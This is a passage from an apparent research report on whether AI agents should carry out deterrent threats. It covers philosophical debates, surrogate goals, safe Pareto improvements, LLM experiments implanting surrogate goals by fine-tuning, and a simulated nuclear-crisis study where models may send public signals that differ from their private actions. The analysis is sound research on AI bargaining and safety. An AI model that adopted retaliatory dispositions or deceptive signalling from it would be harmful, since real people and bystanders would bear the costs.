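Kavka held that a good agent would have to corrupt itself to acquire the intention to retaliate, but he also thought that this self-corruption could be right. He compared three people who face a disaster that only a real intention to retaliate would prevent. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, the second succeeds in corrupting himself, and the third tries and fails. Kavka suspected that we admire the third most. We respect the first for his love of virtue, but may suspect that he cares more about his own purity than about the people who will suffer.

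Kavka also concluded that it can be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform itself if its willingness to retaliate is what prevents a disaster. By the same reasoning, a developer who finds that a deployed model is vengeful can't assume that removing the trait would be an improvement. The developer would first have to ask whether the trait is deterring anyone.

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, denies that the agent needs to have a defect. He agrees with Kavka that threatening can be right when retaliating would be wrong, and disputes only what this implies about the person who threatens. In one of his examples, Smith knows that a certain injury would make her psychotic, with disastrous results for whoever inflicted it. This deters people who would like to injure her, and she declines an available treatment. Kroon sees nothing irrational in Smith as she is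 now, since she is only using a fact about herself to her advantage.

Smith, however, doesn't intend anything, and Kroon wants to show that a rational person can intend to retaliate. His account relies on anger. A defender imagines the attack, finds that the thought makes her want revenge, and decides, within that imagined situation, to retaliate. She knows that actually retaliating would be stupid. Her opponents know this too, but they also know that rational people sometimes act irrationally after a great injury, so they would be unwise to bet that she won't. If the attack comes and she retaliates, she has acted irrationally. Kroon calls this bad luck, because a twin with the same character whose threat succeeded would remain fully rational.

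This describes human deterrence well, but much of it does not carry over to a designed agent. Kroon says that his defender isn't relying on an inflexible doomsday machine. The defender's threat works because nobody, including her, knows quite what she would do. A designer who wants dependable punishment is trying to remove that uncertainty, and an agent without anger lacks the weakness that opponents would fear. Smith is a closer comparison, because her reaction is a fixed response that she has chosen to leave in place.

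Her case defends the owner's decision better than it defends the agent. The owner needs to know whether the disposition stays confined to the occasion it was built for. Kroon considers the worry that a willingness to take irrational revenge must show up elsewhere in someone's conduct, and responds by asking for concrete evidence. With a trained model, the owner can look for that evidence by testing.

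### Shielding people who cannot defend themselves

In the cases so far, the defender has been protecting itself, and a designer might reasonably ask owners to accept some losses for the sake of bystanders. It is harder to ask this of people who cannot retaliate and depend on someone else's threat, such as a small state with a powerful ally, or small businesses whose security a larger firm's agent looks after. If that agent refuses to carry out its threat, they suffer the losses. Kavka's doubt about the person who keeps his hands clean applies most strongly to these cases.

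Human protectors are not very good at making credible threats on behalf of others. Kroon observes that people get less angry about an attack on a friend than about one on themselves, and that opponents know it. He says this is why the American threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Western Europe was always hard to believe. The payoffs also make a protector's threat less credible. In the running example, the defender has already lost 10 when it decides whether to lose 2 more. If the attack falls on a client instead, the protector has lost nothing yet and would give up 2 for someone else. A designer can build an agent that responds to an attack on a client exactly as it would to one on its owner, which few governments could credibly promise.

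An agent that reliably punishes attacks may also rarely have to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 challengers would each attack a client if they expected no punishment. If the protector is known to refuse to punish, all of them attack and the clients lose 10,000 units. If the protector does punish, and its threats fail to deter 1% of the challengers, there are ten attacks and ten punishments. The clients then lose 100 units, the protector 20 and bystanders 1,000, a total of 1,120. On these figures, a protector that refuses to punish avoids ten punishments, but its clients suffer 990 more attacks.

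### What challengers have to know

Those figures are based on the assumption that challengers can tell the two kinds of agent apart. Gauthier made the same assumption when he considered only cases in which the other party judges sincerity well and the agent is a poor deceiver. Kavka admitted that such cases might be rare, since bluffing will usually be promising.

If challengers cannot tell the agents apart, they consider both equally likely to punish. If the likelihood they assign is above the threshold, they attack neither, and the punishing agent does no better than the other. If it is below, they attack both, and when the punishing agent retaliates, its owner loses another 2 and bystanders lose 100. So when challengers cannot distinguish the agents, a single owner gains nothing from an agent's willingness to punish in a single encounter.

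Supporters of punishment can answer that the target of a threat needs a reason to put the probability of punishment above the threshold. If that reason is the past behavior of similar agents, every refusal that becomes known lowers the target's estimate a little, and an owner whose agent bluffs successfully is benefiting from other agents having punished. The case for punishing agents also depends heavily on how well outsiders could detect a refusal built into software.

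### The people outside the calculation

Gauthier's calculation leaves out bystanders. By his figures, a defender should make a threat if it would fail less than 83% of the time. If the bystanders' loss of 100 counts equally with the losses of the defender and anyone it protects, a failed threat causes a total loss of 112, and the highest acceptable failure rate falls to 10/112, or about 9%. At a failure rate of 10%, the protector of 1,000 clients would carry out 100 punishments, and the total loss would be 11,200, more than if it had always refused to punish. Counting the challengers' gains and losses as well lowers the limit to about 3%.

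Those who favour punishing agents can accept this and dispute the numbers. The example favours refusal in one respect, because it assumes that an unpunished attack harms only its target, whereas real attacks often hurt others too. If each attack also caused bystanders a loss of 10, the limit would rise from 9% to about 16%.

Some critics will reject this calculation altogether, because the punishment deliberately harms bystanders who have done nothing. Kavka proposed a compromise in which we do what is most useful only where it prevents grave harm and injustice and carries at most a small risk of an act that is wrong in itself. Someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong can accept that principle, as long as they don't also prohibit taking a risk of doing so. A stricter follower of Kant, who also forbids deliberately imposing serious risks on innocent people, would reject it,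 and would have to reject agents that punish in this destructive way, however rarely they did so.

Kavka distinguished deliberately risking a killing, as a driver does by speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking a deliberate killing, as a mild young man does by joining a violent gang. Building a countervalue punishing agent is a risk of the second kind, because the agent will kill by design if the threat fails. The designer can't pass the responsibility to the machine, either. MacIntosh argues that installing a device to retaliate if attacked, and the retaliation that follows, can be parts of one long action. He compares this to the case of a poisoner who repents after the victim has drunk, when there is no antidote, but who has still killed freely.

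So a designer who installs the disposition needs good reason to believe that the threat will rarely fail and that sensors will rarely report attacks that didn't happen. None of these limits account for such false alarms. Weaker reasons would be enough if the punishment did less damage to bystanders. If bystanders lost 10 instead of 100 and the harm to the challenger stayed the same, the 9% limit would rise to about 45%.

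## Designs that make punishment harmless or smaller

Refusing to carry out a threat avoids the destruction that punishment would cause, but it may also lose the deterrent that a punishing agent keeps. Some researchers look for designs between refusing and punishing, because deterrence only requires the challenger to expect that attacking will leave it worse off, and there may be less damaging ways to create that expectation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes this approach as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if the harm were unchanged. A designer can change what the threat strikes, how severe it is, what triggers it, or which targets are off limits.

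### Giving the target something harmless to lose

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research on the subject, traces surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann gave them their name a year later. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with a business dispute. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants him out of the local market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves. If the agent refuses and Alice keeps her word, she has wasted $100 and Bob's business suffers. A surrogate goal changes this as follows:

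1. Bob picks an act that would cost Alice as much as the advertisements but would not hurt him, such as burning $100 of her own money.
2. He builds his agent to care about preventing that act exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements.
3. Alice learns this and threatens to burn her money instead.
4. The agent gives in as often as it would have given in to the original threat.
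5. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

In the earlier extortion example, the target lost 5 by giving in and 10 if it resisted and the threatener carried out the threat. Suppose the target receives 100 such threats, gives in to 90 and resists 10, and the threatener carries out all 10. The target loses 450 by giving in and 100 by resisting. With a surrogate goal, it still loses the 450 but not the 100. Baumann said the idea does not prevent the loss of resources to extortion, and suggested combining it with other defences.

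His example was an agent that strongly wants to prevent anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur by accident, so the new goal would rarely affect the agent's other decisions. He thought it would be even safer if the agent considered larger spheres worse. Someone who wanted to make a threat more severe could then threaten to create a larger sphere, and would have less reason to add a death threat.

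The surrogate threat also has to be about as attractive to the threatener as the real one. If it is much more attractive, the target will receive more threats. If adopting the surrogate makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish the target for adopting it by harming what the target really values. If the two threats are equally attractive, the threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate, so the Effective Altruism Foundation proposes making the surrogate slightly easier to threaten.

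Neither side may know exactly which threat is cheaper, an obstacle that Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, lists among the most important. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) puts the target's expected benefit at

p × T × P(surrogate is cheaper to threaten)

where p is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat and T is the harm it would do. If p is 10%, T is 10 and the surrogate is cheaper with probability 70%, the target gains 0.7 out of a possible 1. Making the surrogate cheaper would raise the 70%, but it would also weaken the target's bargaining position, since a threatener who loses less by carrying out a threat can hold out for more.

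Another problem is that once an agent cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate, then a third, each slightly easier to threaten than the last. It could end up giving away much more than it would have with one surrogate. Baumann proposed making the agent value keeping its goals as they are, but he was not sure how to do this.

### Safe Pareto improvements

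A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised surrogate goals by asking when such a change is safe, meaning that it is an improvement however the parties would otherwise have behaved. In their setting, players have representatives play a game for them, and can jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the players themselves. The players don't have to agree on how the original game would have gone.

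*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Two drivers can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The second driver never concedes voluntarily, because swerving always gives that driver a higher payoff. Before playing, the drivers agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine what they do and what they pay each other.

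| What they choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The choices compare as they did before, so neither driver has a reason to choose differently. No outcome is worse for either driver. In three of the four cases, the second driver concedes and the first shares the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash 5 times out of 12 and otherwise both swerve.

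The agreement must keep the crash, which happens when both sides dare, unpleasant for them. If it made the crash a good outcome, both would dare more often. Similarly, a harmless punishment can spare bystanders but must still take away something the challenger's decision-maker cares about.

That loss can be a payment to someone else instead of destruction. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, the players always choose the actions with the largest total payoff, then pay an outsider whatever they would have lost by playing as they otherwise would. In a version of Chicken where the total is −18 if both dare and 6 in every other case, the outsider receives 24 whenever both would have dared. If each would dare one time in six, the right to these payments is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players sell it beforehand and split the price. When both would have dared, they lose as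 much as before, but nobody crashes.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 to see how often such improvements are available. Agreements with payments between the players were possible much more often than earlier kinds of agreement. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to choose.

The parties must make these agreements before the dispute, so the agreements offer no protection against a stranger who attacks without warning. But they are easier to enforce than surrogate goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that courts or reputation can enforce a promise if others can see afterwards whether someone broke it. With a surrogate goal, the threatener has to see into the agent's decision-making.

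### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether AI agents built on language models can hold a surrogate goal, and know of no earlier experiments on this. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost the restaurant. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers took 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in.

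They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure used separate requests to the model. The first asked whether someone was threatening to burn their own money, the second rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and the third asked for a response to the rewritten text.
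- The last method was the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three steps are separate so that the model receives only an ordinary threat in the third step. If its input showed that the threat was a surrogate threat, and therefore that its user was in no danger, the model might resist more often.

The researchers mainly measured how far a model's rate of giving in to surrogate threats after the change differed from its rate of giving in to the matching ordinary threats before it. They squared this difference, so a score of 0.001 means a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure did not measurably change how the models responded to ordinary threats, but the simple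 prompt did.

The two better methods differed in their side effects. The researchers also had GPT-4 generate situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. They kept 1,216 after filtering and measured how much each method changed the model's decisions in them.

| Method | Approximate change in decisions |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
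| Simple prompt, model reasons in writing first | a little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 |
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | more than 10 |

A 9-point change could matter to an owner, because the agent might start spending money to stop strangers from burning banknotes. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on performance in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often.

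The researchers used old models, namely versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes in detecting and rewriting threats. They may also more readily identify burnt money as harmless, which would make the single-prompt method harder to get right.

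The researchers had to create some of the behaviour they were trying to preserve. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes matching the two responses trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The final instructions corrected both tendencies. The experiments also had no threatener, so they don't show whether a real one would switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

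### What a refusing threatener would need from its opponent

Surrogate goals change the target of a threat. Bob's agent has the new goal, and Alice can still run the advertisements if she prefers. The designer of a refusing agent controls only the threatener, so they can't give the opponent a surrogate goal. But a defender could combine the two ideas by carrying out threats against an opponent's surrogate goal and never inflicting real harm after its threat has failed.

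In the running example, suppose the challenger's agent considers the creation of a platinum sphere exactly as bad as the real punishment. It still compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 40, so its deterrence threshold remains 11%. If the threat fails, the defender loses 2 by making the sphere, and bystanders lose nothing.

This works only if the defender knows what the surrogate goal is. Baumann points out that an agent that already has a surrogate goal has an incentive to keep it secret, because revealing it invites threats, so it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. The challenger's agent must also be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat of real harm, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls concession equivalence.

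The agent that has the surrogate goal must also be the one that decides whether to attack. Its owner doesn't care about platinum spheres. After an attack and a surrogate punishment, the owner has gained 5 and lost nothing, so the owner would want to overrule the agent and attack. Bob's case is different because his agent is deciding whether to give up something of his, and he doesn't want to provoke Alice.

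The hardest requirement to meet is that the challenger have a reason to adopt the surrogate goal. If the defender would punish, adopting one protects the challenger's owner from a loss of 45. If the defender is known to refuse, there is no real threat to deflect, and a surrogate goal would only give the defender new leverage over the challenger. The owner could also tell the agent to take surrogate threats seriously only when they come from someone who would otherwise do real harm. That fits the center's definition, which compares equally credible threats, because a known refuser's threat of real harm isn't credible.

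A defender that refuses to carry out real punishment would therefore depend on other agents that do, since they are the reason challengers have surrogate goals. Alternatively, a defender could carry out real punishment only against opponents that offer no harmless substitute. It would still be a punishing agent, but it would give opponents a reason to adopt surrogate goals, and it would do less real harm as more of them did.

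Human opponents seldom offer a substitute, but the center mentions single combat and "counting coup" as precedents. In counting coup, warriors of the North American Plains won honour by touching an enemy. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal for a country's success.

### Smaller punishments that challengers can count on

A designer who can't rely on the opponent's goals can make the punishment smaller. A punishment that leaves the challenger at −5 has a deterrence threshold of 5/10, or 50%, compared with 5/45, or about 11%, for one that leaves it at −40. At those probabilities, the challenger's expected gain from attacking is the same:

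0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0

8/9 × 5 − 1/9 × 40 = 0

A punishment of −5 deters the same attack as one of −40 if the challenger thinks the first is just over 50% likely to be carried out and the second just over 11% likely.

Smaller punishments do not necessarily harm bystanders less. The next table assumes that bystanders' losses shrink in proportion to the challenger's and that the defender punishes as often as the threshold requires.

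| Punishment leaves the challenger at | Deterrence threshold | Bystanders' loss from one punishment | Bystanders' expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 11% | 100 | 11 |
| −20 | 20% | 56 | 11 |
| −5 | 50% | 22 | 11 |
| −1 | 83% | 13 | 11 |

The last column never changes, because at the threshold the challenger's expected loss always equals the 5 it hopes to gain. A milder punishment that hurts bystanders in the same proportion only spreads the same damage over more occasions. It avoids the rare catastrophe, which matters most to people who worry about extreme outcomes. But the main benefit comes from replacing countervalue punishment with a penalty that affects only the challenger, such as a fine, a forfeited deposit or the loss of access to a market, because the bystanders' loss can then be close to zero.

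Threats to impose such sanctions are also more credible. In the running example, a forward-looking defender would accept a loss of 2 to punish an attacker only if that lowered the chance of a later attack by more than 20 percentage points. If the loss is 0.2, a reduction of more than 2 points is enough. A third party could hold a deposit and pay it out automatically, so the defender would not have to decide again after an attack whether to punish. After a false alarm, the third party can return the money. A refusing agent can also use all of these sanctions.

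The main objection is that mild sanctions leave little margin for error. Suppose the true chance of punishment is 60%, but an optimistic challenger believes it is 30%. Only the severe threat still deters that challenger. Larger prizes cause the same problem. If the challenger stands to gain 40, a punishment that leaves it at −5 deters only if the challenger expects a chance of punishment above 40/45, or about 89%. A defender who can trace only 80% of attacks to whoever made them can't reach that level, even by punishing every traced attack. A punishment of −40 would need only 50%. Some challengers also have no assets a court can reach. Dependable sanctions therefore suit frequent disputes over moderate stakes between parties that both have something to lose, which probably describes most dealings between commercial AI agents but not an invasion.

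Targets can also limit the size of threats. Baumann mentions a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to build agents that stop counting losses beyond a certain level, so that a threatener gains nothing by threatening anything worse.

### Threatening only when the other side refuses a fair split

The careful commitments in the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, described earlier, don't change the punishment but use it only against an opponent that rejects a particular division of the prize. Usually, many divisions would leave both agents better off than they would expect to be without a deal, so the agents need a rule for picking one. The agenda suggests two standard rules. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

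The main objection is that a small disagreement about fairness can set off the punishment. Suppose two agents divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything without a deal. The first values every dollar equally. The second values each extra dollar less than the last, with satisfaction that grows as the square root of its share. The Nash rule gives the first agent 67% of the money and the second 33%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 62% and 38%. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 105%, and they punish each other over 5% of the money.

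An agent could promise to back down if its commitment clashes with another agent's. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why it might not want to, using the example of two AI systems that can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. If one system is known to back down, the other has reason to demand more, so both may prefer to stay rigid. The center suggests committing to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns making offers, which can handle small differences better than a single take-it-or-leave-it demand.

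Careful commitments also fit some disputes better than others. Splitting something is reasonable when two parties have comparable claims to it, but when the defender already owns it, any split rewards the challenger for threatening to take it.

Renegotiation doesn't require agents to agree on what is fair. In the center's example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a powerful AI system that will succeed them. One demands that its own values receive a 50% share. The other demands 80% for its values and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Under renegotiation, both keep these demands, but each also promises to fight for control without the device if the talks fail and the other has made the same promise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a formal version, in which programs replace a wasteful outcome with one that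 is better for both sides. Neither agent has to change its goals. In another variant the center describes, both sides simulate a war and honour the result.

The agent with the doomsday device has become a conditional refuser, which gives up its worst punishment only against opponents that accept the same arrangement. Agents may make higher demands once they know that failed talks do less harm, just as people with insurance may take fewer precautions. The center's main safeguard requires each agent to demand no more from an opponent that joins the arrangement than from one that stays out.

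### Refusing only countervalue punishment

An agent can also decide whether to refuse based on the punishment's target. Such an agent never punishes by attacking a population or anything civilians depend on, but it may destroy the challenger's weapons, computing equipment or military funds, even those not used in the attack. This goes beyond self-defence, which a full refuser also allows itself. Suppose such a punishment leaves the challenger at −15 and harms bystanders by 10 instead of 100. The deterrence threshold rises from 11% to 25%, which is still low, and each failed threat does far less damage.

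The closest formal work is on disarmament, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld define as a commitment not to take certain actions. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game allows disarmament that is a safe Pareto improvement, so no known method stays fast as games grow. Giving up countervalue punishment isn't a safe Pareto improvement in general, because the defender can end up worse off if the threat against the population was what prevented attacks. The defender avoids this loss only if challengers still believe in the remaining punishment strongly enough to be deterred by it.

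The main objection to threatening an opponent's weapons instead of its cities is that doing so can make a crisis more dangerous. An opponent that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first, and Ellsberg's critical risk is the threshold at which that reason becomes decisive. A threat against cities doesn't create the same pressure, because striking first would not save them. Cold War strategists faced this conflict between sparing civilians and keeping a crisis stable, and it remains if an agent is designed to refuse only strikes on certain types of target.

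AI agents pose a further difficulty because their means of attack may be cheap. An attacker that rents servers for a day might lose only 1 if the defender destroys everything it used, leaving it with a payoff of 4. Even certain punishment would not deter it, so the defender would have to rely on the ordinary sanctions that a fully refusing agent can also use.

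## How much deterrent power refusal gives up

A threat can lose most of its credibility and still deter as many attacks as before. It stops deterring altogether only when challengers are sure that nobody will carry it out. A refusing agent may therefore give up no deterrent power or a great deal of it, depending on how sure challengers are that nobody will act and on what else they have to fear.

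### Between certain punishment and certain refusal

In the running example, every challenger would gain 5 from an unpunished attack, so the threat deters all of them above 11% and none below it. Real challengers differ in what they stand to gain. Suppose that their gains range evenly from 0 to 20, and that punishment still leaves an attacker at −40. Rearranging the formula for the deterrence threshold shows that a believed probability q deters every challenger whose gain is less than

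40q / (1 − q)

| Believed probability of punishment | Deters gains below | Share of challengers deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | any amount | all |
| 1/3 | 20 | all |
| 1/5 | 10 | half |
| 1/9 | 5 | a quarter |
| 1/21 | 2 | a tenth |
| 0 | 0 | none |

These challengers are all deterred if they expect the defender to punish one attack in three, so a defender that always punishes deters no more of them. Deterrence weakens only when the chance they expect falls below one third. Suppose 100 of them each consider attacking, and the defender loses 10 from each attack. Its total loss is zero if they put the chance of punishment at one third, 500 at one fifth, 750 at one ninth and 1,000 at zero.

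Heavier punishment reduces the deterrent power lost through refusal, as long as attackers see some chance that the agent will punish them. If punishment left an attacker with a payoff of −400, a 5% chance of it would deter everyone. Deterrence would then depend almost entirely on whether attackers were 95% or 100% sure that the agent would refuse.

The result also depends on the assumption that challengers' gains are evenly spread. If all the challengers stood to gain between 15 and 20, a one-in-five chance of a −40 punishment would deter none of them, and a challenger hoping to gain 200 would attack unless it thought punishment at least 83% likely. If nobody stood to gain more than 5, a one-in-nine chance would deter them all. So as its credibility falls, a defender with something very valuable to protect loses its deterrent much sooner than one facing many attackers who each have little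 to gain.

The same arithmetic applies to a population of agents. Suppose challengers know that two thirds of the agents refuse and the rest punish, but cannot tell which agents are which. They expect punishment one time in three, and every challenger holds back. If nine tenths of the agents refuse, the threat still deters about 22% of challengers.

### What else a challenger has to fear

Even a challenger that is certain of the agent's refusal may have reasons not to attack. The attack may fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and a refusing agent keeps it in full, because blocking an attack is self-defence. Suppose a failed attack costs the challenger 5 in wasted effort, and the defence stops a share b of attacks. The challenger's expected gain is then

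(1 − b) × g − 5b

A defence that stops half of all attacks deters the quarter of challengers who would gain less than 5. Stopping two thirds of attacks deters half of the challengers, and stopping four fifths deters all of them. A one-in-three chance of losing 40 to punishment was enough to deter everyone, so blocking has to be much more dependable than punishment to have the same effect. Blocking deters least when attackers lose little by failing. If they lost only 0.5, as someone trying stolen passwords might, the defence would have to stop about 98% of attacks to deter every challenger.

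Others may also punish the attacker, and the challenger's estimate q covers punishment from any source, including an ally, a court or an owner who acts without the agent. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* cites a 2015 study by Johnson, Leeds and Wu, which found that states with stronger and more credible defence pacts were less likely to be targeted in a militarized dispute. If challengers think an ally would punish one successful attack in five, they behave as if the agent would punish one in five. But if the ally's punishment is as destructive as the one the agent refuses to inflict, bystanders are no better off for the agent's refusal.

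These protections add up. For example, a defence that stops half of all attacks deters a quarter of the challengers, as does an ally that would punish one in nine of the attacks that succeed. Together they deter just over half. Ordinary sanctions raise the figure further. An owner with good defences and reliable allies may lose little by having an agent that refuses, while an isolated owner who is easy to attack may lose nearly everything the threat protected.

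### Doubt about an armed agent

A challenger may also be unsure what an armed opponent would do, whatever that opponent has said. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called the resulting caution existential deterrence. He argued that the existence of the weapons deters because nobody can predict what would happen if a war began. Lewis used Bundy's argument in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* to dismiss Kavka's paradox as good fun for philosophers but irrelevant to actual nuclear policy.

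The paradox requires a defender who knows that retaliation would achieve nothing. Lewis thought that no president could know this. After a large nuclear attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some were. He would not know how much of the country was left, how many weapons the enemy still had, or whether the enemy had done its worst. A counterattack might be useless slaughter, but it might also destroy missiles that were about to be fired, or be the only way to stop the war.

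Lewis concluded that those in charge of the weapons should intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He thought this would provide "deterrence galore". Even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would kill a great many people, since the Soviet Union had not kept its weapons apart from everything else. Soviet leaders also could not know exactly what the Americans intended, or be sure that the Americans would not do something worse once they were angry. American plans for massive strikes were public knowledge, and Lewis thought they frightened an enemy even if nobody meant to follow them.

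Kavka and Kenny objected that this must still depend on a threat of pure vengeance, the threat to answer an all-out attack on the population with another. Lewis replied that people under such an attack could not recognise it as all-out. They would strike back in the hope of saving something, and the prospect of this retaliation would deter well enough.

Lewis comes closest in this literature to defending refusal on grounds of deterrence. His retaliators never knowingly inflict useless punishment, and he expects them to lose almost no deterrent power as a result. This fits the arithmetic of expected harm, because when the punishment is as severe as a nuclear strike, an attacker's small doubt that the retaliator will hold back is enough to deter the attack.

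Lewis's argument is harder to apply to AI agents. His retaliators would counterattack on the mere chance of limiting the damage. A refusing agent could do the same only under a loose definition of self-defence. In most commercial disputes, the defender can also find out what has happened and see that punishment would repair nothing. Lewis also relied on human anger. With an AI agent, any remaining doubt about whether it will refuse has to come from elsewhere, such as suspicion that its training failed or that its owner would step in, and good evidence that it will refuse would reduce that doubt.

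### Threats worth carrying out

Zagare rejects the view that possessing terrible weapons is enough to deter. He counts Bundy among the "classical" deterrence theorists who held it, and argues that their theory contradicts itself. Many of them modelled a nuclear standoff as a game of Chicken, in which mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side would gain by attacking an opponent that holds back. To explain why peace lasted, the theorists had to assume that governments were rational when deterred but irrational when threatening mutual destruction.

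Perfect deterrence theory, which Zagare developed with Marc Kilgour, removes the contradiction by applying Selten's test at every point in the game. Zagare calls a threat "credible" only if it is rational to carry out, which is a stricter use of the word than elsewhere in this report. He calls a threat "capable" if carrying it out would leave the attacker worse off than if it had not attacked. In the theory, a capable threat is necessary for deterrence to succeed but does not guarantee it.

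By Zagare's standard, the threat in the running example is capable but not credible. In a single encounter, a forward-looking defender whose payoffs everyone knows deters nobody, so replacing it with a refusing agent gives up no deterrent power. Refusal gives up deterrent power only if the alternative is an agent that would punish, or if challengers are unsure whether the defender would punish, because a known refusal removes that uncertainty.

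Zagare also shows that a defender can sometimes deter without a credible threat. In his game, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. The defender then concedes or resists, and if it resists, the challenger backs down or fights. If fighting is the worst outcome for both, the challenger would back down when it met resistance. The defender can foresee this and would resist, so the challenger never makes the demand, even though the defender would rather concede than fight. If the challenger would instead rather fight than back down, the defender would concede, so the challenger makes the demand.

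The two versions differ only in the challenger's willingness to continue after meeting resistance. Resisting a demand is not punishment, so an agent that refuses to punish can still resist. It loses nothing by refusing to punish challengers who give up when resisted, but it is exposed to those who would continue.

Lewis and Zagare differ mainly over what each side knows. In these examples from Zagare, all the players know each other's preferences, whereas in the war Lewis describes, nobody knows enough to say which retaliation would be useful. When Zagare lets the players be unsure of each other's preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, but there are usually others in which deterrence can fail. So Zagare agrees that uncertainty can keep the peace, but would not rely on it as Lewis does.

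His advice on weapons follows from the same theory. Beyond a certain point, making war more destructive adds nothing to deterrence, and it can make a promise to defend an ally harder to believe. He therefore supports minimum deterrence, a threat severe enough to deter but not so severe that nobody would expect its owner to carry it out. The threshold formula leaves this out because it treats the severity of a punishment and the belief in it as independent. Suppose a defender raises its punishment from −40 to −400, and challengers lower their estimate of the chance of punishment from one third to 4%. The defender then deters 83% of challengers, down from all of them.

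A designer could have the agent give up the most destructive punishments but keep responses that leave it no worse off, such as seizing an attacker's deposit. Challengers will expect those responses even from an agent that refuses to carry out its other threats.

Zagare cites a good deal of evidence for his theory from the history of states. Danilovic found in 2002 that a state's interests in a region were a better predictor of whether it could protect others there than the coercive bargaining tactics Schelling's followers recommended. Quackenbush tested the theory's predictions directly and found general support for them. However, Zagare is assessing his own theory. Governments also judge each other's interests partly from geography and long experience, and a challenger that meets an unfamiliar AI agent has much less information to judge from.

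### GPT-5.2's restraint in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It picked the action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other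 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win.

Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were as follows:

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | won 6 of 6 | won 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | won 1 of 4 | won 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | won 0 of 4 | won 6 of 8 |

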